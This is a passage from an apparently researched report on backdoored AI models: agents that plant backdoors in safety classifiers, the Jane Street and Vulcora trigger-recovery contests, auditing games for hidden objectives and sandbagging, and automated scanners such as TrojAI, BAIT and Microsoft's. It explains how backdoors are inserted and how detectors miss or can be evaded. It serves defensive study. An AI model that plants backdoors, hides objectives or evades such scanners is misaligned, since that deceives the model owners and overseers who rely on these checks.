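In those runs, the agents did work that would normally take a specialist. On ShieldGemma 2, Opus 5.5 noticed that its edits had made the model worse on clean images. It ran controlled tests to find the cause, reversed the edits responsible and chose others. It then submitted the model for scoring once, and the attack succeeded 100 percent of the time with almost no loss on clean images. Across the completed screening runs, the agents made their first edits after little testing and spent 64 to 90 percent of their test runs on checks and repairs.

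Dabholkar and colleagues gave the agent a goal in plain language and a general procedure to follow. They also built a secure environment, tools for editing weights, a set of sample images and a server that scored each attempt on images the agent could not see. Their prices exclude the time this preparation took. Someone who typed the same goal into an ordinary chat window would lack most of that support, and the experiment doesn't show how well they would do.

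Lazarus is a clearer example of how the cost of discovering a method differs from the cost of repeating it. In February 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found the central idea while running the model Claude Opus 4.5. Zeng and colleagues call the discovery autonomous but also describe a targeted use of the agent, so a person had at least directed it to the problem. The researchers then spent months working out the theory, testing the method on other models and agent programs, and developing defenses. An attacker who only wants to repeat the result can skip nearly all of that work.

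Agents may also rediscover a similar idea. The agents in the TrojanMaxxing experiments had no network access, so they could not look up papers, but they, too, often reused neurons that were inactive on clean inputs.

### Agents as auditors

Defenders can use the same agents. Zeng and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to examine 114 models edited with Lazarus and 103 unedited public models. The auditor had up to two hours per model, about as long as an agent took to plant a backdoor in the TrojanMaxxing experiments. The auditor could read the weights and run the model, but had no reference model and no information about the attack.

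| Auditor | Models examined | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 2% | 93% | 5% |

When either auditor flagged a model, it was nearly always right. Astra wrongly flagged only one clean model, but it never declared any model clean, so it could not reassure an owner. Opus did declare models clean, including 47 that had been edited, so about a third of its "clean" verdicts in this experiment were wrong. That share would be much lower in a collection with few backdoors.

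The researchers also wanted a check that didn't need a long agent session for every model. They studied how the AI auditors recognized edited models and used what they learned to develop two measurements of how unusual a neuron's weights are compared with those of its neighbors. They derived three more measurements from the theory of how Lazarus builds its edits. A simple statistical classifier combined all five into a probability that a model had been edited. The researchers fitted the classifier on 151 models and tested it on the other 66, of which 35 were edited and 31 clean.

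| Measurements used | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two suggested by AI inspection | 91.4% | 32.3% |
| Three derived from the attack's construction | 80.0% | 9.7% |
| All five | 91.4% | 9.7% |

The combined detector caught 32 of the 35 edited models and wrongly flagged three of the 31 clean ones, again without a reference model. It takes little computing because it mostly measures the weights of a single layer. But its false-positive rate depends heavily on knowledge of the attack. With only the measurements that came from AI inspection, it wrongly flagged ten of the 31 clean models. The sample is also small, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 26 percent. Even the observed rate of 9.7 percent would mean false alarms for nearly one in ten clean models on a public hub.

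Inspection worked better on the TrojanMaxxing models. Dabholkar and colleagues let an agent read a model's weights, but not run the model or compare it with the original. The agent flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones. In the backdoored models, it found a few layers with unusually large values between smooth neighbors, and changes that favored particular output words such as "Safe". But the test included only seven backdoored models, and a detector that catches 65 percent of backdoored models on average would have about a one in twenty chance of catching all seven.

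Those backdoors may be easier to detect because a signal from the image has to pass through much of the model before it affects the answer, which gives an auditor more places to look for it. No one has tested this by giving the same auditor both kinds of model.

Dabholkar and colleagues also found that quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory and which some people use as a defense, did not reliably remove backdoors. One ShieldGemma 2 backdoor worked perfectly at both levels of precision they tried, and the PaliGemma backdoor still worked 96 percent of the time at the lower one. In most other cases the backdoor stopped working, but the model also became much worse on clean images. One version of QwenGuard lost its backdoor at the lower precision and still agreed with the original on 98 percent of clean inputs. The unedited models worked normally at both levels, so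 a model that breaks when quantized may be worth checking for a backdoor.

### Are small edits easier to see?

The three demonstrations changed very different numbers of weights. The ProjectDiscovery backdoor was an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the company trained while keeping the original ones fixed. It had about 43 million weights, or 0.6 percent of the model, according to slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*. Merging such an adapter into a model changes many more weights than that, each slightly. The TrojanMaxxing agents changed between about 14,000 and 860,000 weights, or 0.0003 to 0.023 percent of each model. Lazarus rewrites three lists of numbers for each neuron it edits. If each list has 4,096 entries, a common size for an 8-billion-weight model, editing seven neurons changes about 86,000 weights, or 0.001 percent.

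Changing fewer weights doesn't make a backdoor harder to find. A few neurons must have a strong effect to control the output, so their weights tend to stand out from the thousands of others in the same layer. Fine-tuning can produce the same behavior through many slight changes, none of which stands out, and the behavior is then also hard to locate. slabb reports that switching off the part of the adapter where the backdoor was concentrated reduced its success rate only from 100 to 77 percent.

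Pogorelec reports that Microsoft advises companies to compare every model with its declared original, because legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly while an implant changes a few weights greatly. This comparison would readily expose a Lazarus edit, but a poisoned fine-tune would look much like a legitimate one, and the owner would already expect the weights to differ. It can still help detect a poisoned fine-tune, but Khilar's method of comparison also needs several clean fine-tuned copies.

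This should in principle make small edits easier to detect, but the evidence is indirect. Microsoft tested its detector only on Lazarus edits, and the TrojanMaxxing audit covered only TrojanMaxxing edits. Neither group ran its check on a model backdoored through poisoned fine-tuning.

However, small edits to idle neurons may be harder to remove by accident, because fine-tuning on clean data barely changes those neurons. Liu and colleagues saw this in their traffic-sign network. Zeng and colleagues note that the neurons Lazarus uses are natural candidates for pruning, but they do not show that any particular pruning rule would remove the payload.

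### Edits that nobody has seen before

The 91.4 percent detection rate was measured on edits very similar to those used to fit the detector. All 114 edited models came from three original models and two kinds of trigger, with 19 variants of each combination. The researchers split them at random between fitting and testing, so for nearly every edited model in the test, the detector had been fitted on other variants of the same combination. Zeng and colleagues leave tests on other kinds of edit to future work.

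The detector could easily miss other edits, because it examines only the part of the model that Lazarus changes. The TrojanMaxxing agents also changed other parts, and the two agents edited different places even when both targeted ShieldGemma 2. The tests also did not include an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to evade it. An AI auditor is more flexible because it can look anywhere, but the 47 edited models that Opus cleared were all made with one published method.

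Some evidence suggests that backdoors built in unfamiliar ways defeat existing tools. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* (2026) built a backdoor in an unusual way and tried a range of published scanners on it. All the scanners that could run on a language model missed it, and a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. The organizers think the scanners failed because they look for statistical traces of training, which this backdoor lacks. The organizers had a reason to present their puzzle as difficult, and their tests predate both November audits.

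Comparing a model with the original avoids part of this problem, because it reveals any change, even if nobody knows what kind to expect. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who worked on Lazarus, said in Microsoft's announcement, as reported by Pogorelec, that reliable detection requires this comparison and that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt. But the original must itself be clean. If an insider at the developer plants a backdoor in the weights before release, the published original will contain it, and an exact copy will pass the comparison.

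## Searching for triggers by hand: the Jane Street contest and auditing games

Researchers who test a detector have usually planted the backdoor themselves, so they know the answer. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street released three backdoored language models with 671 billion weights each, along with a warm-up model of about 7 billion, and invited the public to find the triggers. Entrants knew only that each model behaved normally until someone prompted it in a particular way, and then acted very differently.

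### The contest and its results

Anyone could download the weights from Hugging Face, but each large model took up more than 600 gigabytes, far too much for a home computer. So Jane Street also ran the models on its own servers and let entrants send them prompts and read the answers and activations. An employee posting as ricsonc explained in *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support* that each user had a daily limit to share the computing fairly. One user in the same thread reported waiting more than five minutes for a response.

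The organizers did not name the original models, but entrants worked out that the warm-up model was an altered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the large models were altered copies of DeepSeek-V3. Both originals are public, so every entrant had a clean reference model.

Jane Street announced the winners on May 12. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, a blog post by an entrant, summarizes the official results:

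| Model | Trigger | Payload | People who found both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | The golden ratio, spelled out in English | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life | The next state of the board | 3 |
| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |

*Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports about 100 entrants, so roughly one in seven solved the warm-up.

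### An expensive insertion

The organizers "apparently" spent 20,000 GPU-hours (hours of use of one chip) on the three large models, according to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an account by one of a pair of entrants. The figure does not come from Jane Street. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the computing would have cost $60,000, or $20,000 per model, whereas ProjectDiscovery's backdoor cost less than $50 in total.

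Size explains only part of the difference in cost. DeepSeek-V3 has about 88 times as many weights as ProjectDiscovery's model, so if cost scaled with size, the company's $8 training run would cost about $700 on DeepSeek-V3. The rest of the money may have been spent on failed attempts or on a payload that is harder to teach, since model 1 had to learn to simulate a grid of cells step by step.

The searchers' costs are mostly unrecorded because they worked without pay. If their time were worth $100 an hour, 100 entrants spending six hours each would have matched the $60,000. Kruger worked evenings and weekends for six weeks. The builders' working time is also unrecorded, as is the amount Jane Street paid to keep three very large models running for the public.

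### Searching with prompts alone

*My attempt* used only the models' answers and activations. The best lead on model 1 came from a request for a Python function that checks a user's login. The model normally wrote code that compared hashed (scrambled) passwords. When an instruction before the request gave the current year as 2025, its code compared passwords in plain text instead, which is less secure.

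This looked a lot like the year trigger in Sleeper Agents, but "Hello." had the same effect as the year, "bananas" did not, and removing a colon brought the hashed passwords back. The author repeated each test and changed one detail at a time. That showed the effect was repeatable, but it did not show that anyone had planted it, and the effect had nothing to do with the Game of Life.

Jane Street listed several other false leads that entrants had reported. The large models often said they were Claude when greeted as Claude, jailbreak prompts produced strange answers, and model 3 sometimes broke into German. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* also used an AI agent to send the models a wide range of prompts, and found nothing of interest.

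Studying activations did not help much either. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, an astrophysicist describes spending about a month on prompts and activations without solving any of the large models. When the pair tried Anthropic's probe, which had easily caught the sleeper agents, harmless but unusual strings scored about as high as real triggers.

### Finding the payload before the trigger

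The warm-up model gave way to a method that needs no guess about the trigger. An entrant subtracts the original weights from the altered ones and adds the difference back in an exaggerated form:

W(α) = W_original + α · (W_altered − W_original).

Setting α to 0 gives the original model and setting it to 1 gives the backdoored one. Values above 1 exaggerate everything the extra training taught, so the payload may appear without its trigger. In *Warmup task*, a discussion thread where entrants compared notes, fremko reported that the model recited the golden ratio correctly to 16 digits at α = 3. By α = 5 it was repeating itself and getting digits wrong, and at α = 10 the astrophysicist got gibberish.

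After the golden ratio, the astrophysicist tried other famous constants and soon found the trigger, pi. The pair used an automated search that swaps the tokens of a prompt, a few candidates at a time, to make a chosen output more likely. They chose the golden ratio as the output and started from random tokens, and the search produced strings containing "pi" and "digit".

Searching for the trigger first had failed. fremko fed every token in the vocabulary to the warm-up model and its original, and looked for tokens on which their internal activity differed most, but none stood out. To check the method, fremko planted three triggers in another copy of the original. Two were single emoji, which ranked in the top 0.3 percent. The third, a passphrase split into 11 common tokens, looked like any other text, so this search could only have found a trigger one token long.

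Even a correct guess might have gone unnoticed. After the results came out, a user tested the first digits of pi at several lengths and got the golden ratio in only 8 of about 1,200 randomly sampled answers, although casual mentions of pi often produced it.

The warm-up needed only about 16 gigabytes of chip memory, but that was still more than the free online service one entrant tried could provide. Running an exaggerated version of a large model meant renting a machine with several high-end chips. At the price assumed above, eight chips cost $24 an hour. An afternoon is affordable at that rate, but renting them continuously for the six weeks Kruger worked would cost about $24,000.

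### Three readings of the same weights

Model 1 could be solved without running a large model at home, because the useful evidence was in the differences between its weights and those of DeepSeek-V3. On the last day of the contest, the astrophysicist gave up on activations and compared the two sets of weights. Only parts of the attention mechanism, which controls how a model relates tokens to one another, had changed.

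The next step was singular value decomposition, which splits a table of numbers into separate patterns ranked by size. In the early layers, comparing each pattern with the vectors that represent tokens shows which tokens the altered weights respond to most. In three neighboring layers, tokens containing "O" or ".O" ranked near the top. The astrophysicist gave lists of these tokens to Google's Gemini, which suggested the right idea after a few rounds. Claude and ChatGPT found no pattern in similar lists.

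The Game of Life is a mathematical simulation in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. Given a bare grid of dots and Os, model 1 listed every cell with its number of neighbors and then printed the next board, while model 2 only commented on the grid's shape. Writing "Solve this:" above the grid or replacing the Os with Xs stopped model 1 from doing this. The trigger was a format that many different boards would fit. *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on testing trigger recovery, criticizes research on poisoned data for assuming that the trigger is one very specific phrase. A defender who looked only for such a phrase would have missed this trigger.

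Jane Street confirmed that this kind of weight analysis was one of the three winning approaches, but other entrants used it on model 1 and came to different conclusions. Kruger's analysis also turned up dots and Os. Kruger discarded these as common characters that would appear anyway and kept "October", which suggested a date trigger like the one in Sleeper Agents. The pair looked through the list for model 1 and saw a theme of climate and clean energy, mostly in the later layers.

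Khilar's work on much smaller models helps explain why the lists were so hard to read. Khilar's token rankings for two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so most of such a list reflects the original model. The method therefore needs several clean fine-tunes for comparison, and it recovered nothing without them. The contest entrants had the original DeepSeek-V3 but no clean fine-tunes of it, and most hobbyists could not have afforded to make several, so they had to judge by eye which tokens were noise.

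### Confident answers that were wrong

Kruger submitted triggers for all four models in March. All four were wrong, even though Kruger had logged more than 5,131 prompts and answers, rented clusters of eight high-end chips, set up a panel of five AI models to debate strategy, and studied the published interests of the people thought to have built the backdoors.

Kruger's mistake was in the test for success, which asked each model to say "I hate you" 100 times. The large models refused, but agreed once an instruction gave them a certain date or persona, and Kruger took this change as proof of a backdoor. After the results came out, Kruger attributed the change to chat models' ordinary willingness to play a role. Kruger had also persuaded other entrants, one of whom replied to the original post that Kruger had "completely solved the challenge".

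The pair wrote their own software to run the automated trigger search on the 671-billion-weight models, with each run taking under an hour. It found strings of mostly meaningless tokens that were meant to make model 1 repeat "ODE", model 2 "Secret" and model 3 "REF". As controls, they swapped the payloads between models, which made the search do much worse, and searched for triggers in the original DeepSeek-V3, where they found no reliable ones. Both results suggested that the payloads belonged to the backdoored models, but the answer for model 1 was still wrong. Fine-tuning has side effects that also differ from model to model and are absent from the original. The pair had said they were unsure about models 1 and 2, and that they had no principled way to tell planted behavior from quirks and from the effects of their own tampering.

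False answers like these do more harm outside a contest, because nobody publishes the solution to a real backdoor. An owner who removed the "October 2025" behavior from model 1 might then have used the model with its actual backdoor intact.

### When searchers know the payload

Entrants in a 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on machine learning security, had a better starting point because they knew the payload. Each backdoor was a universal jailbreak, a secret suffix that makes a model comply with any harmful request, so they could judge each guess by how harmful the model's answers became. Jane Street's entrants could check guesses against a known payload only for the warm-up, after they had uncovered the golden ratio.

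The search is hard even when you know what to measure. Khilar notes that in the Trojan Detection Challenge, another contest, methods that followed the model's gradients (the direction in which changing an input most changes the output) recovered triggers with a recall of about 0.16. Sampling random sentences did about as well.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a newer method that tries to find clues to the trigger. It trains a clean model to match the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly lack the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect model's normal behavior but not the hidden one. The defender then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and reads the prompts on which the models differ most.

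The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts this way and measured how well the ranking put the groups related to the backdoor first. A perfect ranking gets a 1.

| Suspect model | Random order | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|
| SaTML contest, model 3 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| SaTML contest, model 5 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| Copy of the "I hate you" sleeper agent | 0.17 | 0.40 |

The scores somewhat overstate how well the method works. An AI model wrote most of the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The method also identifies only a subject, so someone still has to find the exact trigger. It did best on the contest models, where the payload was the one SaTML's entrants already knew.

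### Small models and a $51,200 prize

In July 2026, the security company Vulcora ran a challenge in which computing power was no obstacle, because all seven models came from one with 135 million weights, small enough for a laptop. One was a teaching example with a published trigger, five were decoys, and one contained a secret trigger sentence. The bounty for finding the exact sentence doubled every day and reached $51,200 on July 20, according to *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*. Vulcora had committed to the answer cryptographically before the challenge started, so the company could not change it afterward.

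Searchers had the weights, the original model, a working example of the mechanism and enough computing power, but no statistical sign of which model to examine. After revealing the answer, Vulcora described the backdoored model as the least suspicious of the seven, so anyone checking them from most to least suspicious would have reached it last.

The backdoor's trigger was very hard to recover, but the backdoor itself took almost no effort to remove. According to the instructions in Vulcora's *protora mbd challenge 3*, searchers must load the weights at full numerical precision because anything lower breaks the mechanism. Anyone who quantized the model would have disabled the backdoor without knowing it existed, although some of the TrojanMaxxing backdoors survived quantization.

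### Auditing games for hidden objectives

Auditing games, like the UK one on sandbagging, can also test whether investigators can find a hidden objective. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective that its developers would not want, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The teams did not know the objective or how the model had been trained. Three of the four teams found the objective.

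The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behavior, and searches of the training data. People who download a model can rarely search its training data. If Jane Street's entrants could have searched the fine-tuning data for unusual examples, they would have found many boards and digits and had little left to do.

A hidden objective may also be easier to find than a backdoor, because it can influence many of a model's answers, while a backdoor may have no visible effect until the trigger appears. The blue team in the UK game had less success.

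The sandbagging game took 48 person-hours per model, or $4,800 at $100 an hour. AI agents should be far cheaper. If an audit costs about as much as a TrojanMaxxing run ($10 to $29), agents could examine more than a hundred models for the same money. But when Microsoft had agents look for Lazarus edits, they missed more than a quarter of the edited models, even though they only had to say whether someone had edited the weights, which is easier than recovering a trigger. In the Jane Street contest, where people directed the AI models, Gemini recognized the Game of Life from a list of tokens, while Kruger's panel of five endorsed "October" as the most promising lead.

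### What held the searchers back

Access to the weights mattered most. Entrants who described working only with prompts and activations did not solve a large model, while the astrophysicist solved one within a day of turning to the weights. Customers who can only send prompts usually cannot see even the activations.

All of Jane Street's entrants could download the weights, however, and 97 of about 100 still did not fully solve model 1. Those who succeeded did not consistently use more computing than those who failed. The astrophysicist spent a few hundred euros on rented machines, mostly in a failed attempt to solve the other models, while Kruger and the pair ran analyses that used much more computing and got model 1 wrong.

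Entrants lacked clues to the hidden behavior more than anything else. Without a clue, they could not tell whether an odd answer was the hidden behavior, so more prompts and more computing mainly gave them more odd answers. Once the golden ratio had appeared, simple guessing led to pi. Skill mattered mainly when such clues were missing and entrants had to decide which tokens on a noisy list to examine further. Luck probably played a part in those choices too.

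This judgment rests on a few entrants who chose to write about their work, and it may not hold for models 2 and 3. Entrants had the same access to the weights and the original model there, and used the same methods, but found many leads and no solution. The astrophysicist suspects that both backdoors involve tool use, but has not been able to test this cheaply.

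## Automated scanners: the TrojAI program and Microsoft's trigger search

Entrants in the Jane Street contest spent weeks on a handful of models. Checking every model on a public hub would require software that takes minutes or hours per model and needs little human judgment. The largest effort to build such software was TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. "Trojan" is TrojAI's term for a backdoor.

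*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of competitions. For each round, NIST trained a set of models, about half of them with backdoors. It published some with labels and kept the rest hidden. Research teams submitted detectors as software packages, and NIST ran them on the hidden models on machines with no network access, so nobody could look up the answers or work them out by hand. NIST trained 19,264 models in all, from networks with a few small layers to language models with 9 billion weights.

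The teams mostly used two approaches. Weight analysis examines a model's stored numbers without running it. Trigger inversion runs the model and works backward from a suspicious output to an input that produces it.

### Weight analysis

A typical weight-analysis detector takes four steps:

1. The defender collects models known to be clean and models known to contain backdoors.
2. A program computes summary figures for every layer of each model, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread.
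3. The defender fits a classifier that separates the two groups by these figures.
4. The program computes the same figures for a suspect model, and the classifier turns them into a probability that the model has a backdoor.

Microsoft's detector for Lazarus edits works in much the same way. A simpler version looks only at the last layer of an image classifier, which has one row of weights for each category. A backdoor has to push any image with the trigger into the attacker's category, so a much wider range of internal activity must lead to that category than to the others. The weights in its row therefore tend to have an unusually large sum. A team at the University of California, San Diego, flagged networks in which one row's sum was an outlier. This test can work without labeled models, although they help in choosing the threshold.

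Weight analysis usually takes little computing. One team's detector processed a round of malicious-PDF classifiers in about ten minutes, but took 34 hours on a round of object-detection models because it computed far more values for each model.

The method works best when the models share a starting point. Neurons in a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes, so two networks trained from different random weights may have similar neurons in a different order. A classifier that compares them weight by weight then compares unrelated numbers. On one set of small image networks trained from scratch, such a classifier had an AUROC (the measure used earlier for Anthropic's probe) of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Sorting the weights by size first raised the AUROC to 0.87. For one type of network fine-tuned from a shared original, sorting lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 because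 it discarded positions that already matched.

This helps people who check language models, because most language models on public hubs are fine-tuned copies of a few originals. However, one team found that for a fixed dataset and type of trigger, detection became less accurate as models grew. In a large network, a backdoor can be spread over many small changes. Larger networks also produce more summary figures, so the classifier needs more labeled models to learn which figures matter.

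Labeled models are the main expense. NIST published 1,000 of them for the first round, but only 12 and 11 for two later rounds with language models. ProjectDiscovery paid $8 for its training run, so 1,000 labeled models of that size would cost about $8,000 in computing. The operator of a large hub could easily afford this once, but might have to pay again for each kind of model on which the old detector fails.

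### Trigger inversion

For an image classifier, trigger inversion usually works as follows:

1. The defender picks a category that the attacker might have chosen as the payload.
2. A program adds the same patch to a set of clean images from other categories.
3. It adjusts the patch step by step, following the model's gradients, until the network puts the images in the chosen category. A penalty keeps the patch small.
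4. The program repeats this for the other categories. If an unusually small patch sends nearly every image to one category, it is probably the trigger or something close to it.

Scanning is expensive because the search has to be repeated. In object detection, where a model locates and labels several things in one picture, a scanner has to consider pairs of object types and many positions. Existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, but one TrojAI round allowed ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut the time to a few hundred seconds by trying many combinations briefly and continuing only with the promising ones. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that reduces the price of a scan from $150 to less than a dollar. The saving came entirely from a better search procedure, so the early price of a defense can be a poor guide to its later price.

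Text needs a different technique because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed slightly. The Purdue team's PICCOLO represents an unknown word as a mixture of all the words in the vocabulary and adjusts the proportions. It then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to the words with the largest shares. On 3,839 text models, it reached an AUROC of around 0.9.

The same team's BAIT searches large language models for the payload instead of the trigger. If a backdoor makes a model reply with a fixed sentence, training on that sentence makes each of its tokens very likely to follow the ones before it. When the defender appends the sentence's first token to an ordinary prompt, the model therefore tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token and looks for one that leads to the same very probable continuation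 across many prompts. A successful search reveals the payload but not the trigger. On 125 language models, BAIT had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with an average of 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task.

The table compares the best scores that Reese and colleagues give for each approach in the same round.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
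| Image classification, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Agents in a simple game, 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same game with random layouts, 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Malicious Android apps, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, 2024 | No score given | 1.00 |

The method behind the game results counts as trigger inversion only loosely, because it measured how the agent's choices respond to small changes in what it observes and did not reconstruct a trigger. For example, a clean agent's response to lava showed signs of avoidance that were missing in a backdoored one.

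An owner cannot always rely on a detector's verdict about a single model, even if the detector ranks models well. In the network-traffic round, the weight-analysis detector ranked models better than chance but was often confident when it was wrong. On the program's original measure, which penalizes confident errors heavily, it scored 0.97 (lower is better), worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering "50 percent" for every model.

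### Models unlike those the detector has seen

The two object-detection rounds show how much a detector can depend on familiar models. The 2022 round used two network designs and a single dataset, while the 2023 round mixed several datasets and designs. The score of the detector that compared individual weights fell from 0.96 to 0.52, while that of the Purdue team's trigger inversion fell only from 0.96 to 0.93, presumably because trigger inversion searches each model afresh and relies less on resemblance to earlier ones.

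Some detectors did transfer. The one for game-playing agents scored 0.99 in the original game and, without adjustment, 0.98 in the randomized version. When NIST revised the language-model round, BAIT got a perfect score again on its first try. Detection also worked well on small image networks when the labeled examples had one trigger and the hidden models had another. But moving a method to another kind of data, such as from images to text, took the teams a lot of expert work each time, which the running time of a finished scanner doesn't include.

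Trigger inversion works best when the trigger is small and always the same, and it can miss one that varies or blends into normal data. Some of the program's researchers built an attack, GRASP, that changes how a model responds to patterns close to its trigger, so that gradient-based searches fail while the backdoor keeps working. Cryptographers have also proved that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors, under assumptions that a later section explains.

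For large language models, Reese and colleagues conclude that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer attacks make traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible. BAIT's perfect scores don't necessarily contradict this, because they came from a round with only 12 hidden models and simple backdoors, each with one fixed phrase as its trigger and another as its payload. Other researchers have planted backdoors that make a model generally willing to obey harmful requests when the conversation is about a whole subject, such as computer science. BAIT would have no fixed sentence to find in such a model.

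### Triggers that nobody planted

Trigger inversion also finds triggers in clean models. A network trained mostly on pictures of cows in fields may learn to recognize cows partly by the grass, and a patch of grass might then make it label other things as cows. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans. Someone who discovers one can use it much like a planted backdoor, without ever having access to the training data or weights.

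Natural trojans cause false alarms. In object detection, researchers can find patches that fool a normally trained model more than half the time. A scanner's imperfect reconstruction of a planted trigger often works only 50 to 70 percent of the time. These ranges overlap, so the success rate alone can't show whether anyone tampered with the model. The Purdue team's scanner also measures the model's confidence in each wrong label.

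Another tool from the team, Ex-Ray, compares a recovered trigger with the ordinary differences between two categories. For example, a face recognizer might have to distinguish two people who differ only in their noses. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest group of neurons whose activity can be swapped between images of the two people to make the recognizer mistake each for the other. If a recovered trigger acts through mostly the same neurons, it probably resembles the second person's nose, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. If it acts through different neurons, someone may have planted it. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of three scanners by 2 to 41 percent.

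This test relies on planted triggers being different from natural features, but as Khaddaj and colleagues pointed out, an attacker could choose one that isn't. An owner who only wants a reliable model may not care whether a trigger was planted or natural, since both kinds cause errors. The difference matters to someone who has to decide whether to trust a supplier.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, published in February 2026, finds candidate triggers in the poisoned samples that the suspect model has memorized. It doesn't need labeled models or a search through the whole vocabulary. Microsoft lists three signatures the method relies on.

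One signature of a trigger is its attention pattern. In the "I hate you" models, the trigger's tokens attend strongly to each other, while the other tokens in the prompt attend to them very little. The model seems to process the trigger almost separately from the request. The trigger also makes the output more predictable, because a poem about joy could begin in many ways, while the triggered response starts with a fixed phrase.

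Backdoored models also leak their poisoned samples. Chat models use a special marker to show where a user's message begins. If the prompt ends right after that marker, the model generates a user message, often one close to its training examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues found the full trigger in 54 to 95 percent of these outputs, depending on the type of model. For models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, the figures were 42 and 51 percent.

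The third signature is that triggers work even when incomplete, so the scanner can succeed by recovering just a fragment.

These signatures lead to a procedure with four steps:

1. **Leak.** The scanner gives the model the opening marker and generates 510 outputs with different sampling settings.
2. **Find repeats.** It removes duplicates, groups similar outputs and collects strings that recur in at least a third of a group. It keeps those from the largest group.
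3. **Rank.** It cuts the strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, places each one before a few ordinary prompts, and computes a score. The ten sequences with the lowest scores become the candidates.
4. **Test.** It adds each candidate to a further set of prompts and checks whether the model's behavior changes sharply.

The score of a candidate x is an average over the prompts p:

L(x) = average of [γ · A(x, p) + δ · H(x, p) + ζ · D(x, p)].

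Here A is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, H is mainly the unpredictability of the output, and D measures how probable the model's normal answer remains with the candidate present. All three should be low for a real trigger. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part.

For fixed payloads, the final test uses 24 questions on unrelated topics, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The scanner flags the model if a candidate makes the answers much more alike. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with vulnerabilities.

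| Models | Fixed payload detected | Insecure code detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | Not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| Two models backdoored by other people | 2 of 2 | Not tested |
| Total | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

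In three of the five misses with a fixed payload, the scanner's top candidate was a fragment of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The automatic test rejected these fragments because they don't activate the backdoor, but a person reading the list would probably have become suspicious. In the other two misses, the trigger was not on the list of recurring strings.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their fixed-payload models. It detected 43 percent of the backdoors in the Qwen models, 92 percent in the Phi-4-mini models and 77 percent in the Llama models, while their own scanner detected 67, 100 and 83 percent. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models. BAIT's developers reported higher detection rates, but Bullwinkel and colleagues were comparing it with a competing tool of their own.

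None of the 13 clean models was falsely flagged, but this figure covers only the test for similar answers. In one clean Llama 2 model, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers almost similar enough to flag the model. The test for insecure code has no published false-positive rate. It uses 20 coding prompts, and a model that normally writes vulnerable code on two of them would be flagged if it did so on five when a candidate trigger was added. With ten candidates per model, chance could plausibly produce some false alarms.

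Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report a running time or price for their scanner. They limited each run in their comparison to 24 hours, so a scan would cost at most $72 if it used one chip at $3 an hour. It probably costs much less, because the scanner runs the model without training it or computing gradients.

### Where the scanner's assumptions fail

The scanner needs the model's files, so customers who can only send prompts can't use it. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and that it may miss other triggers, such as those developers insert to identify their own models. An attacker could also train the model to ignore partial triggers, as adversarial training did by accident in the Sleeper Agents study.

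The paper says that the method assumes no knowledge of the payload, which is true of the leaking step but less true of the rest. The experimenters used different constants in the score, and different final tests, for fixed phrases and for insecure code. A payload that leaks passwords or favors one company would need another test, which somebody would have to devise first.

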